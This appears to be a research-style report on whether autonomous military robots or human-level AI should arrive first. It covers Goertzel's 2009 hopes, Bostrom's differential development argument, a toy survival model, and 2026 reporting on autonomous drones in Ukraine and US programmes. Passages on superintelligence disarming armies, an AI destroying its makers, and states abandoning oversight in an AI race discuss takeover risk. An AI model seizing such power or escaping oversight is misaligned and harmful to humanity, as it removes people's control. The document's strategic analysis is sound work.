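# Should military robots be developed before or after human-level AI?

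## Who asked whether military robots should come before human-level AI, and what did they mean?

Military robots are uncrewed machines that armed forces use in war, whether a person steers them, supervises them or leaves them to act alone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. Armies have bought robots without waiting for AGI, but a few writers have asked whether the long run would go better if AGI came first. In this report, "robots-first" means that capable autonomous military robots are widespread before AGI exists, and "AGI-first" means that they become widespread only after it.

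The question came up while US forces were quickly acquiring robots. No robots accompanied the advance from Kuwait towards Baghdad in 2003. By 2010, some 7,000 unmanned aircraft and 12,000 unmanned ground vehicles had entered the US inventory, according to Singer (2010), in *War of the Machines*. In December 2009, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel ended a blog post with the hope that AGI would arrive first.

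### Goertzel's talk to the officers

Goertzel ran Novamente, a small AI company in Washington, and belonged to the transhumanist movement, whose members want people to use technology to outgrow their biological limits. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots*, Goertzel (2009) described a talk to an audience that was perhaps half uniformed officers. He did not name the event or the place, and his curriculum vitae does not identify them either. Goertzel (2021) wrote there that he had kept no list of his talks, and mentioned only that some were for private government or corporate audiences.

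He was less of an outsider than he made himself sound. The same document lists language software for US Army intelligence in 2003 and 2004, a 2008 Air Force grant for AI agents that played games with people from different cultures in a simulated world, and a contract that year from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The armed forces were also already paying people to think about robot ethics. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), written for the Office of Naval Research, examined risk, ethics and design. In May 2009, *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics* (Blackford, 2009) reported on Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", hardware and software meant to determine when a robot fires and at what.

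Goertzel's talk was mostly theoretical. In a post that September, *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy* (2009), he had matched kinds of moral competence to kinds of memory: reasoned judgment to memory for facts, comparison with earlier situations to memory for events, and good habits to memory for skills. He thought a mature mind needs all of them together, and he told the officers that machines with all of them could eventually be more ethical than humans. Another speaker argued in a recorded talk that robots may sometimes decide to kill. A third wanted an international convention against AIs that make lethal decisions, partly to prevent an arms race. Goertzel replied that nobody could enforce one.

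People in the audience worried that if the United States held back from developing intelligent battlebots, others might pull ahead, with dangerous results. They were curious about Chinese AI research, which Goertzel described as enthusiastic, creative and well funded. He had some first-hand knowledge of it, having led a summer school on AGI at Xiamen University that June and July. He sensed little fear of China itself, since the American and Chinese economies were so closely tied. People feared instead that China might pass advanced AI to parties hostile to the United States.

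At the end of the post, he wrote that he did not have "a great gut feeling about superintelligent battlebots". He acknowledged that in some scenarios they help to bring about a peaceful Singularity and promote human good, but said there were many other scenarios too. He strongly hoped for "peaceful, benevolent, superhumanly intelligent AGI before smart battlebots become widespread", and said that he and his colleagues were working on it.

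Goertzel's declared political aim was a "positive" Singularity. Five days after his post, Danaylov's *Dawn of the Kill-Bots* (2009) quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Danaylov also used the word more narrowly, for the moment when machine intelligence is born. In either sense, the Singularity could go well or badly, which is why Goertzel specified a positive one. He wrote that he remained generally anti-war, but that military force might count as a good thing to the extent that it helped bring about that outcome. *11 Thrilling Action Hero Quotes Delivered by our Robot Overlords* (2009) saw "potential horror" in this passage, though it granted that Goertzel explored the subject thoughtfully. It then presented film heroes' catchphrases,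 altered by Google Translate, as lines a battlebot might say.

### A hope without an argument

Goertzel stated a preference about whether military robots or AGI should come first, but did not argue for it. He did not describe any of the bad scenarios. His hope depends on AGI being benevolent and doing something about armed robots, but he did not explain why it would be benevolent or what it would do.

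Goertzel said a little more on the first point the next year, on the discussion list of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats of human extinction. *Risks from computers like Terminator II* (2010) reproduces the exchange, in which he suggested that people could potentially build an AGI that was stable by design. When a correspondent asked for the basis of this hope, he cited an architecture called GOLEM and an argument for its stability that was only partly formal. Even a complete proof of stability would not show that an AGI was safe, since a stable system can have bad goals. Goertzel has remained optimistic. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira introduced him as someone who strongly disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view of AGI risk.

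*Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (2010), Goertzel's post about ideal societies, comes closest to explaining what the AGI would do. It describes a world of small self-governing communities under a light central government, with police to stop the communities from invading or robbing one another. Goertzel suggested that a benevolent superhuman AI might serve as that government. If it did, there would be little use for rival robot armies, though he did not draw this connection himself and the post doesn't mention battlebots. An AI in that position would also need more force than anyone it policed, which makes its benevolence matter even more.

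The hope probably looked more practical to him in 2009 than to most people. His 2006 talk was titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 Singularity Summit he said he had just seven years left, and the original ten-year figure had assumed that people really tried. On that schedule, AGI could arrive in about 2016, possibly before armies had made their robots smart.

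Goertzel also chose between a beneficial, superhuman AGI and ordinary battlebots, so he was comparing the best case of one technology with the average case of the other. Almost anyone would make the same choice. But developing AGI first doesn't guarantee that it will be beneficial, meaning that its long-run effects on humanity are good, both through its own conduct and through how people use it. The harder choice is between battlebots now and an AGI that may or may not turn out well.

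### What other transhumanists and AGI researchers said

Nikola Danaylov published his five-part series on Singularity Weblog between 16 and 20 December 2009. In the first part, he suggested that later generations might remember Iraq and Afghanistan as the wars in which machines began to make increasingly autonomous decisions about killing people, and as the prelude to a war between humans and robots.

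His evidence that machines had begun deciding whom to kill was thin. Much of it concerned SWORDS, an armed ground robot made by Foster-Miller. Danaylov relayed a journalist's report that the army had pulled its three SWORDS robots out of Iraq almost at once, and an army official's remark that a gun had started moving when nobody intended it to. He also relayed the manufacturer's denial, in which it said that three robots were still there and that none had ever moved without a command. The magazine Strange Horizons reported that SWORDS had lost all its funding and had never received permission to fire a shot.

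The last part of the series comes closer to the question of order. Danaylov argued that arming machines could threaten the human species if other technologies are also moving the world towards the Singularity, though not by itself. Better armed and better trained machines would be more able to destroy humanity if they ever came to intend it. He saw war among humans as a separate danger, because a large enough war could delay the Singularity by destroying the means of technical progress, or prevent it by killing everyone. The first danger counts against developing military robots first, but the second does so only if robots make such a war more likely. Danaylov never compared the two orders, and he wrote that he was offering no solutions or policy recommendations.

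AGI researchers had been discussing war and machine ethics before either man wrote. According to the AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule*, the workshop held with their March 2009 conference included a talk by Selmer Bringsjord, "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All", and a debate between Hugo de Garis and J. Storrs Hall, "Artilect War or Utopia?" (an artilect is an artificial intellect). Goertzel also spoke there, on whether a kind of surveillance was the best path to ethical AGI.

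One sender to the AGI mailing list took a more practical view. The sender copied Singer's article into a message and urged the list to discuss military robots as technology, because they were the closest thing to real AGI and probably where advances would come soonest. The article appeared in Scientific American in July 2010, so the message cannot have been part of the first response to Goertzel. The sender saw the robots as a step toward AGI, so the question of which should come first hardly arises. Singer's examples give this idea only modest support. He expected great gains in machine intelligence, but the robots he described in service defused bombs, watched roads and fired missiles on a distant operator's instructions.

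### What counts as a smart battlebot

Military robots differ in how much a human controls them. A remote-controlled machine, such as the Predator aircraft, does what its operator tells it. Singer reported that by 2010 the Predator could take off and land on its own and track twelve targets at once, but people still made the decision to attack, and they could be 11,300 kilometres away.

A supervised machine acts on its own decision unless a person intervenes. Singer's example was the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, a 20-millimetre automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. These arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one, so people do their part beforehand by programming the gun. During an attack, the operator can only veto the gun's decision, and has half a second to do so. Singer added that few operators are willing to challenge what they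 take to be the machine's better judgment.

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In an interview on the blog page *Will Uploaded Minds in Machines be Alive?* (2009), the security scholar Armin Krishnan gave the example of the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot from Samsung Techwin that South Korea had introduced. Krishnan said that it can operate autonomously and that it controls lethal weapons, but this does not establish that South Korea ever left one to fire by itself.

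The boundaries between these types are not sharp, since even an old-fashioned mine triggers itself. Krishnan noted that a software upgrade could in theory turn a Predator into an autonomous weapon with no visible change. He also expected each operator to look after more and more robots, until the human nominally "in the loop" was a manager who stepped in only when something went wrong.

All these machines have narrow autonomy at most. C-RAM can hit a mortar shell but cannot plan a patrol or read a map. In January 2009, John Pike, who ran the website GlobalSecurity.org, forecast in the Washington Post that within a decade the US Army would field armed robots with intellects far above human level. *John Pike on "Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield"* (Opinio Juris, 2009) quotes the passage. A robot like that would have general intelligence, so it would itself be an armed AGI. It might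 be the first AGI anyone builds, but it could not come before AGI. Military robots can therefore come first only if their autonomy is narrow, however capable they become.

Goertzel did not make clear which of the two kinds he meant. He had doubts about "superintelligent" battlebots, then hoped for AGI before "smart" ones. If he used both words to mean the same thing, he was hoping that the first superhuman AI would be peaceful rather than a soldier, which is a hope about who builds AGI and for what purpose. If "smart" meant only autonomous, he was hoping that AGI would come before autonomous military robots.

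### Three decisions that the question runs together

Whether to delay military robots is a question of arms control and military procurement. The speaker who wanted a convention against lethal decisions by AI was asking for a delay or a halt, and that request did not depend on any view about AGI. Delaying military robots makes it more likely that AGI will come first, but people can favour or oppose delay for other reasons, such as its effect on civilian deaths or on the balance between rival states.

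Whether to hasten AGI is a separate choice, and Goertzel put his own effort into hastening it. Hurrying AGI also makes it more likely to come first, but unlike delaying military robots, it leaves less time to learn how to make AGI beneficial. Someone who dreads battlebots as much as Goertzel did can therefore consistently refuse to hurry. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) with a list of beliefs that he and Goertzel seemed to share. One was that humanity is on a risky course in general, but that belief alone is not enough to decide whether to build AGI faster or slower.

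Whether to keep AGI out of military hands would remain an open question whichever came first. Krishnan wanted efforts to prevent superintelligent computers that control weapons, and he thought it was not too soon to begin, though he called the danger still very hypothetical. Others believed the military was already trying to build AGI. The blog post *DARPA's 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain* (2010) used that label for SyNAPSE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The agency wanted electronics with about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, in two litres or less and using under a kilowatt of power. Matching those numbers would be far from achieving general intelligence, but the project shows why military control of AGI is a separate question from the order of arrival. If an army's own laboratory produced the first AGI, AGI would have come first and still been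 in military hands from the start.

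## How can the order of two technologies change the outcome?

Goertzel gave no argument for his hope, but he could have used one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) had already made in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, should arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Whether his reasoning also applies to military robots depends mostly on how dangerous the robots are and on what people would do with the extra time if AGI came later.

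### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom was writing about existential risks, which could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He doubted that bans could keep every dangerous technology from being developed, because the world has many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still prevents most of the damage if a few people break it, but a single violation of a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild could cause an existential catastrophe.

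He thought people had more influence over how fast each technology develops, and possibly over which comes first. So he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, for example, people would promote vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

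He worried about nanotechnology because he expected it to produce bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and reproduce. He thought a destructive one would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a dangerous interval between the two. A superintelligence could shorten that interval by making research much faster, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan a human brain and run it on a computer, so anyone who preferred that route to superintelligence might want nanotechnology first.

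A year later, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the argument more simply. If superintelligence is feasible, humanity will probably have to face its dangers one day, whatever it does. People must also survive the dangers of nanotechnology if that comes first, but may avoid them if superintelligence comes first. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

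This argument assumes that neither technology can be put off forever. Bostrom later called a general form of that assumption the *Technological completion conjecture*, the idea that people will eventually obtain every physically possible capability if they don't stop doing research. The argument also assumes that superintelligence would be about as dangerous if developed early as if developed late. That is much harder to accept, because developing it "as soon as possible" conflicts with taking "great care".

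The researcher Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objected to the central step in the 2002 passage, arguing that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, the dangerous interval gets worse. He suspected that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. Around 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and he wondered how much such judgments depend on what people fear at the time. Still, he was coming to think it at least plausible that protective technologies will need superintelligence.

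### Does the argument fit military robots?

Some of Bostrom's argument about nanobots also applies to military robots. Military robots are feasible, since thousands were in service by 2010. They also do little to make AGI safer, because building a machine that defuses bombs doesn't show researchers how to give an AI good goals.

A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, thought that visible progress in robotics might lead the public to take AI risk more seriously. The same reader worried that the attention could also bring in smaller and less careful AGI projects, so it is unclear whether the effect would be good.

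It is less clear that AGI would remove the danger from robots. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", and an AI that could do that could presumably disarm a robot army. He thought superintelligence might follow AGI within days. But if it took years, AGI would meanwhile help every army design better robots without being able to disarm any of them. The power to disarm, once it arrived, would belong to whoever the AI served, and Bostrom listed the risk that its creators would build it to serve only themselves.

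Military robots differ from nanotechnology mainly in that they pose a much smaller danger. A nanobot could destroy the biosphere by copying itself, but present military robots need factories, fuel and maintenance crews. They could threaten humanity's future mainly by helping to start or widen a great war. Bostrom classed even a conventional world war as horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover. Developing AGI before military robots would therefore avoid much less danger than developing it before nanotechnology, while the danger from AGI itself would be the same.

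It is also hard to say which robots a policy of differential development should delay. Nielsen gave the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. It looks defensive, yet many analysts claimed it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming shells is similarly hard to classify, since it can protect a town or an attacking army.

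### Danger that builds up and danger met once

Bostrom's argument combines two kinds of danger that depend on time differently. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction to his 2014 book. A state risk is a danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen. A step risk, sometimes called a transition risk, is a danger people face once, when they go through a transition, however long they waited before it.

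State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous situation quickly. Step risk can be a reason to hurry or to wait, depending on whether waiting makes the step safer.

Military robots without AGI look mostly like a state risk, since every year with them brings new crises in which something could go wrong. The arrival of AGI looks mostly like a step risk, though it could also leave a lasting danger, for instance if rival states each kept their own systems and went on competing.

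### A simple model of the two orders

The following model is original to this report. In it, "survival" means that humanity avoids a permanent disaster of the kind Bostrom defined, so a terrible war from which people recover still counts as survival.

Robots-first survival = (1 − r)^T × (1 − p_R)

AGI-first survival = (1 − p_A) × (1 − q)

- r is the yearly chance that robots cause a permanent disaster while there is no AGI.
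- T is the number of years that people spend with capable military robots before AGI arrives.
- p_R is the chance that the arrival of AGI goes permanently wrong in the robots-first order, and p_A is the same chance in the AGI-first order.
- q is the chance that robots built after AGI cause a permanent disaster.

If military robots come first, humanity has to get through each of the T years before AGI and then the arrival of AGI. If AGI comes first, humanity has to get through its arrival and then whatever robots follow.

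Suppose that r is 0.1%, T is 20 years, p_R and p_A are both 10%, and q is zero. The chance of surviving twenty years with robots is 0.999^20, or about 98%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that AGI goes well gives an 88.2% chance of survival if robots come first. If AGI comes first, the chance of survival is 90%. This illustrates Bostrom's argument that people face the same risk from AGI in either order, but developing robots first exposes them to an extra danger beforehand.

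The advantage is only 1.8 percentage points, and it is easy to lose:

| What changes from the first row | Robots-first survival | AGI-first survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Haste raises p_A to 13% | 88.2% | 87.0% |
| Robots built after AGI bring a q of 3% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Safety work during the wait cuts p_R to 7% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| r is 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

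Developing military robots first is the better order if haste raises the risk p_A above about 11.8%. That is an increase of less than two percentage points, and nobody can measure p_A that precisely.

A q of about 2% is also enough to cancel the advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. If that includes weapons, armies could have much better robots soon after AGI arrives, which is a reason to take q seriously. But q should count only the extra danger in the AGI-first order, such as the danger from armies that have no experience with simpler autonomous weapons, because armies would build the better robots in the robots-first order too. If those robots were equally dangerous in both orders, they would lower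 both survival figures in the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged.

The wait can also reverse the result if people use it for safety work. Cutting p_R from 10% to 7% brings robots-first survival to 91.2%, and a cut to about 8.2% would be enough to break even. But armed robots could also add to the danger once AGI exists, which would raise p_R instead.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) leads to a similar rule for how long to wait. It compares a steady background risk of extinction with the one-off risk of deploying a superintelligence. Waiting is better as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe deployment is greater than the yearly background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, the rule is to wait until the deployment risk is down to about 1%. In the example above, the chance that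 AGI goes well rises from 90% to 93% over twenty years, a relative increase of about 0.16% a year. This is more than the 0.1% a year lost because of robots, so waiting is better.

The 0.1% rate favors the AGI-first side, because Binder used it for the background risk from all causes together, and here it stands for robots alone. If r were 0.01%, the two orders would give almost the same chance of survival. A shorter wait for AGI would also narrow the gap. If AGI were only five years away, the chance of survival with robots first would be 89.6% even with an r of 0.1%.

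Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. If military robots lowered the chance of survival by 0.1% a year, fourteen years with them would lower it by about 1.4%. Starting from an AGI risk of 10%, the delay would raise the overall chance of survival if it brought that risk below about 8.7%.

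### Delaying robots is not the same as hurrying AGI

In the model, holding back robots and hurrying AGI both remove the years of exposure to r, but hurrying AGI also tends to raise p_A. With the same numbers, suppose that twenty years of safety work would cut the AGI risk from 10% to 7% whether or not robots are around. If armies deploy robots now and AGI arrives in twenty years, the chance of survival is 91.2%. If armies instead hold back their robots until AGI arrives in twenty years, it is 93%. If developers hurry and AGI arrives now, it is 90%. AGI comes first in both the best and the worst of these cases.

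The case for hurrying is stronger when other dangers also build up during the wait. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes a prominent view that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which civilisation will either secure stability or perish. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers add another 0.1% a year to the risk, and that AGI would end these dangers too. Delaying robots would not reduce these dangers. The chance of survival falls to 91.2% with delayed robots and to 89.4% with robots from the start. Hurrying still gives 90%, which is now better than having robots from the start but still worse than delaying them.

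It also matters whose losses count. In the model, a year of waiting does no harm unless it brings a permanent disaster, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He supposed that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it arrives and they survive it. On those figures, launching it at once raises their life expectancy even with up to a 97% chance that it kills everyone.

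In his more detailed versions, which allow for safety progress, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. For many settings he recommended reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and found that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who was 58, wrote that the race towards superintelligence affected his own chances of reaching 65.

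Much of the urgency comes from the standpoint Bostrom chose. Goertzel's question is mainly about humanity's long-run future, and someone with that concern can justify waiting much longer. Bostrom noted that one of his earlier papers had shown that even very long delays can be best from that standpoint if they lower existential risk.

### Objections to this way of reasoning

The model treats the arrival dates of robots and AGI as independent, but they may not be, since both technologies use chips and machine learning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in a strategy for superintelligence, listed AI chips and drones together among the supply chains that a state should secure. *Superintelligence 27* describes a similar link between AI and brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer. Research on emulation might instead produce AI that borrows from the brain's design, so someone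 who tries to get the safer technology first could end up with the more dangerous one.

If a policy slows progress on the inputs both technologies share and delays each by five years, their order and the time between them stay the same. The only gain is five more years of safety work before AGI. That may be worth having, but it is a reason to slow AI in general. To change the order, a policy has to target something the technologies don't share. One candidate is the decision to arm a machine and let it choose targets, because a government can refuse to do this without slowing any AGI laboratory.

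A more basic complaint is that the probabilities are guesses. People disagree even about the balance between state risk and step risk. *Superintelligence 27* reports an argument from Kenzi Amodei that the dangers before AI may be larger than Bostrom believed. Astronomers see about 10^22 stars and no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so something probably stops nearly all civilisations before they spread. An AI that took over and spread through space would be visible too, so Amodei reasoned that the obstacle is probably something else, and that it may still lie ahead of us. Readers replied that an AI could destroy its makers without spreading, and that the known dangers don't look deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation. This disagreement is too large for a figure like 88.2% to be reliable.

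The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with advice not to fixate on the specific numbers. That is a fair reply if people use such models to find out which quantities matter. In the simple model, when all these risks are small, AGI-first is better roughly when r times T is larger than q plus the risk added by rushing AGI. Someone who can't estimate any of these quantities may still have a view on whether a rushed AGI project adds more danger than two decades of military robots.

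Finally, states in a race may not have a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that such states may give up oversight of their AI, which would raise p_A in this model. They also proposed a system of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. An attempt to get AGI first could then provoke an attack, a danger that the model leaves out. Binder added that a government that fears for its own survival faces a higher yearly risk than humanity as a whole, so it has reason to deploy a more dangerous AI. If its yearly risk were 1% instead of 0.1%, under the same rule it would deploy at a risk of about 9% instead of 1%. Sharing a new safety technique could then make things worse, by bringing the risk low enough for such a government to deploy while it is still too high for everyone else.

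Nielsen thought Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans on these grounds. He wrote that the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. His best example of a delay that worked was the limits on sales by ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for making computer chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China in 2018, and similar restrictions continued in 2024. Nielsen guessed that copying the technology might take well over a decade. So governments can sometimes delay even a determined rival by years. But advanced chips are useful for both AGI and military robots, so restricting them does more to slow a rival than to change which technology comes first.

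## Which is arriving first?

Military robots are ahead so far. Ukraine and Russia already fight largely with drones, and a few weapons that select their own targets have killed people. But "robots-first" requires capable autonomous robots to be in wide use, and people still appear to pick the targets for most of the machines now in combat. AGI could still come first if it comes soon.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

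Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until July 2026, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He was also calling for a new "Army of Robots", so he had a reason to emphasise the importance of drones, and his figure includes drones with very different amounts of autonomy.

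A pilot steers the common small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, so developers have written software to fly the last part of the route. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law demonstrated its Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone to reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot flew it towards a car, selected the car as the target, and let go of the control stick after a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. An onboard computer then flew the drone to the car. The software can take over for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone.

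A person selects the target and the software only steers, so a drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company, told NPR that his drones were "sort of calculators", no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the comparison seems fair for a drone that only chases what a pilot has marked. He also said it was "not unthinkable" that drones would someday select their own targets.

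Some drones already seem to choose their own aim points. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. People had chosen the gas station and trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The software then chose the final aim point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. On the way, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and killed three people, so the immediate cause of their deaths was bad flying.

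This account comes from a New York Times investigation that relied heavily on Ukrainian officers and experts, who are not neutral but did have physical evidence. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that investigators found no remote-control antennas on such drones. The onboard computer's unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its Jetson Orin modules, though photographs can't show what the software did in flight.

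Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Soldiers had probably died this way earlier. Fedorov said Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as far back as 2024. He also said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

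It is harder to say how common these weapons are. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026; roughly, "It is already impossible to stop the development"), a Ukrainian interviewee said it would be hard to call Russia's use of AI targeting widespread yet, though he admitted he lacked complete information. He said Ukrainians were finding a new Russian test device every two or three weeks, whenever one landed or failed to explode. He expected Russia to scale up very quickly once it had a stable design.

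The computer is no obstacle to that. Versions of the Jetson Orin start at $249, and Tom's Hardware reported that US export controls cover data-centre AI chips but not small modules like this one. Reliability is a bigger problem. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, suffers an error on the way and then threatens civilians or its own side. The expert expected drones to still need operators for at least the medium term. An operator could guide a drone to the right area, and the drone would search for the target itself if it then lost contact. Such a drone would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if a person controlled it for most of the flight.

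A group of drones is a swarm only if the machines divide the work among themselves. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew with about half a dozen others, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them, so it is very unlikely that they were sharing out targets by radio. People may simply have launched several at once.

### Ground robots with human drivers

Ground robots have spread very quickly in 2026, mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Ukraine's military recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), a pace that doubles the monthly count about every four months. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives a matching total for August but includes combat among the tasks, so it is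 unclear how many of the missions were combat.

Robots decide very little in NC13, the best-documented combat unit that uses them. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* gives an eyewitness account of operators sitting at screens and using handheld controllers to spray a line of trees with a robot's machine gun. Other robots carry explosives to enemy dugouts. NC13 belongs to the Third Army Corps, which wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year. But NC13's deputy commander said ground robots struggle with obstacles, cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can, and are too scarce to send in swarms.

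*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine also tried an assault without infantry, but Russian drones defeated the 28 armed ground robots it sent. The absence of soldiers on the ground is not evidence of autonomy, because each robot could still have had a remote operator. Axe thought the defeat would matter little, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed.

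Fedorov has since left government and is setting up a defence company. He told AFP that the company was developing "humanoid-like" robots to replace soldiers, and that the first version would look like "some kind of Frankenstein" (*Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI*, 2026).

### American and Chinese programmes

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) gives the breakdown:

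| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

"Collaborative autonomy" presumably means machines that coordinate with one another, so it is the budget line closest to swarms. It accounts for about 8% of the request, while more than a quarter is for defenses against drones.

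Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has asked for roughly $50 billion more through reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress, and called it a one-time investment. If Congress refuses, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap drones, its chief technology officer said in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

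Expected drone deliveries are smaller than the numbers in officials' speeches. Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", meaning drones that destroy themselves when they strike, and of millions in later years. The most concrete programme is a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, at roughly $2,900 each. The Army expected that plan to deliver only tens of thousands in 2026. Officials call much of this equipment autonomous, but the word covers everything from a drone that holds its course to one that picks whom to kill. The published totals don't show how many will select targets without a person.

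Hegseth also announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) described as a way to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The command is still a plan, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that officials must prepare a path to the command by 1 October 2027 and that some of the powers Hegseth wants for it may need legislation. The Army has ordered faster work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance and "fires" (weapons such as artillery and missiles), so that units can have them by fiscal 2028.

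Far less is public about China. Fedorov told AFP that China, North Korea, Iran and Russia were investing heavily in defence and robotics, but he gave no figures and was urging Western companies to invest in defence at the time. China's role in supplying components is better documented. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider, but that is little evidence of how many autonomous weapons China itself has.

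### What AGI would have to beat

If the US Army keeps to its schedule and Russia scales up as the Ukrainian interviewee expects, autonomous weapons could be widespread by about 2028. Military schedules often slip, so 2030 may be a safer guess. AGI would have to arrive before then to come first.

Forecasters' dates for AGI differ by decades, partly because they define it differently. In this report, AGI means AI that does intellectual work, so it could exist entirely in data centres. Some predictions of explosive progress involve AI that can do all human tasks, including physical ones. AGI in that sense would need capable robots, so it can hardly arrive before them. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, identified the speed of progress in robotics as a key point of disagreement about AI timelines. Someone who expects physical work to take a long time to automate can therefore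 give a late date for "AGI" and still expect an AI scientist or programmer much earlier.

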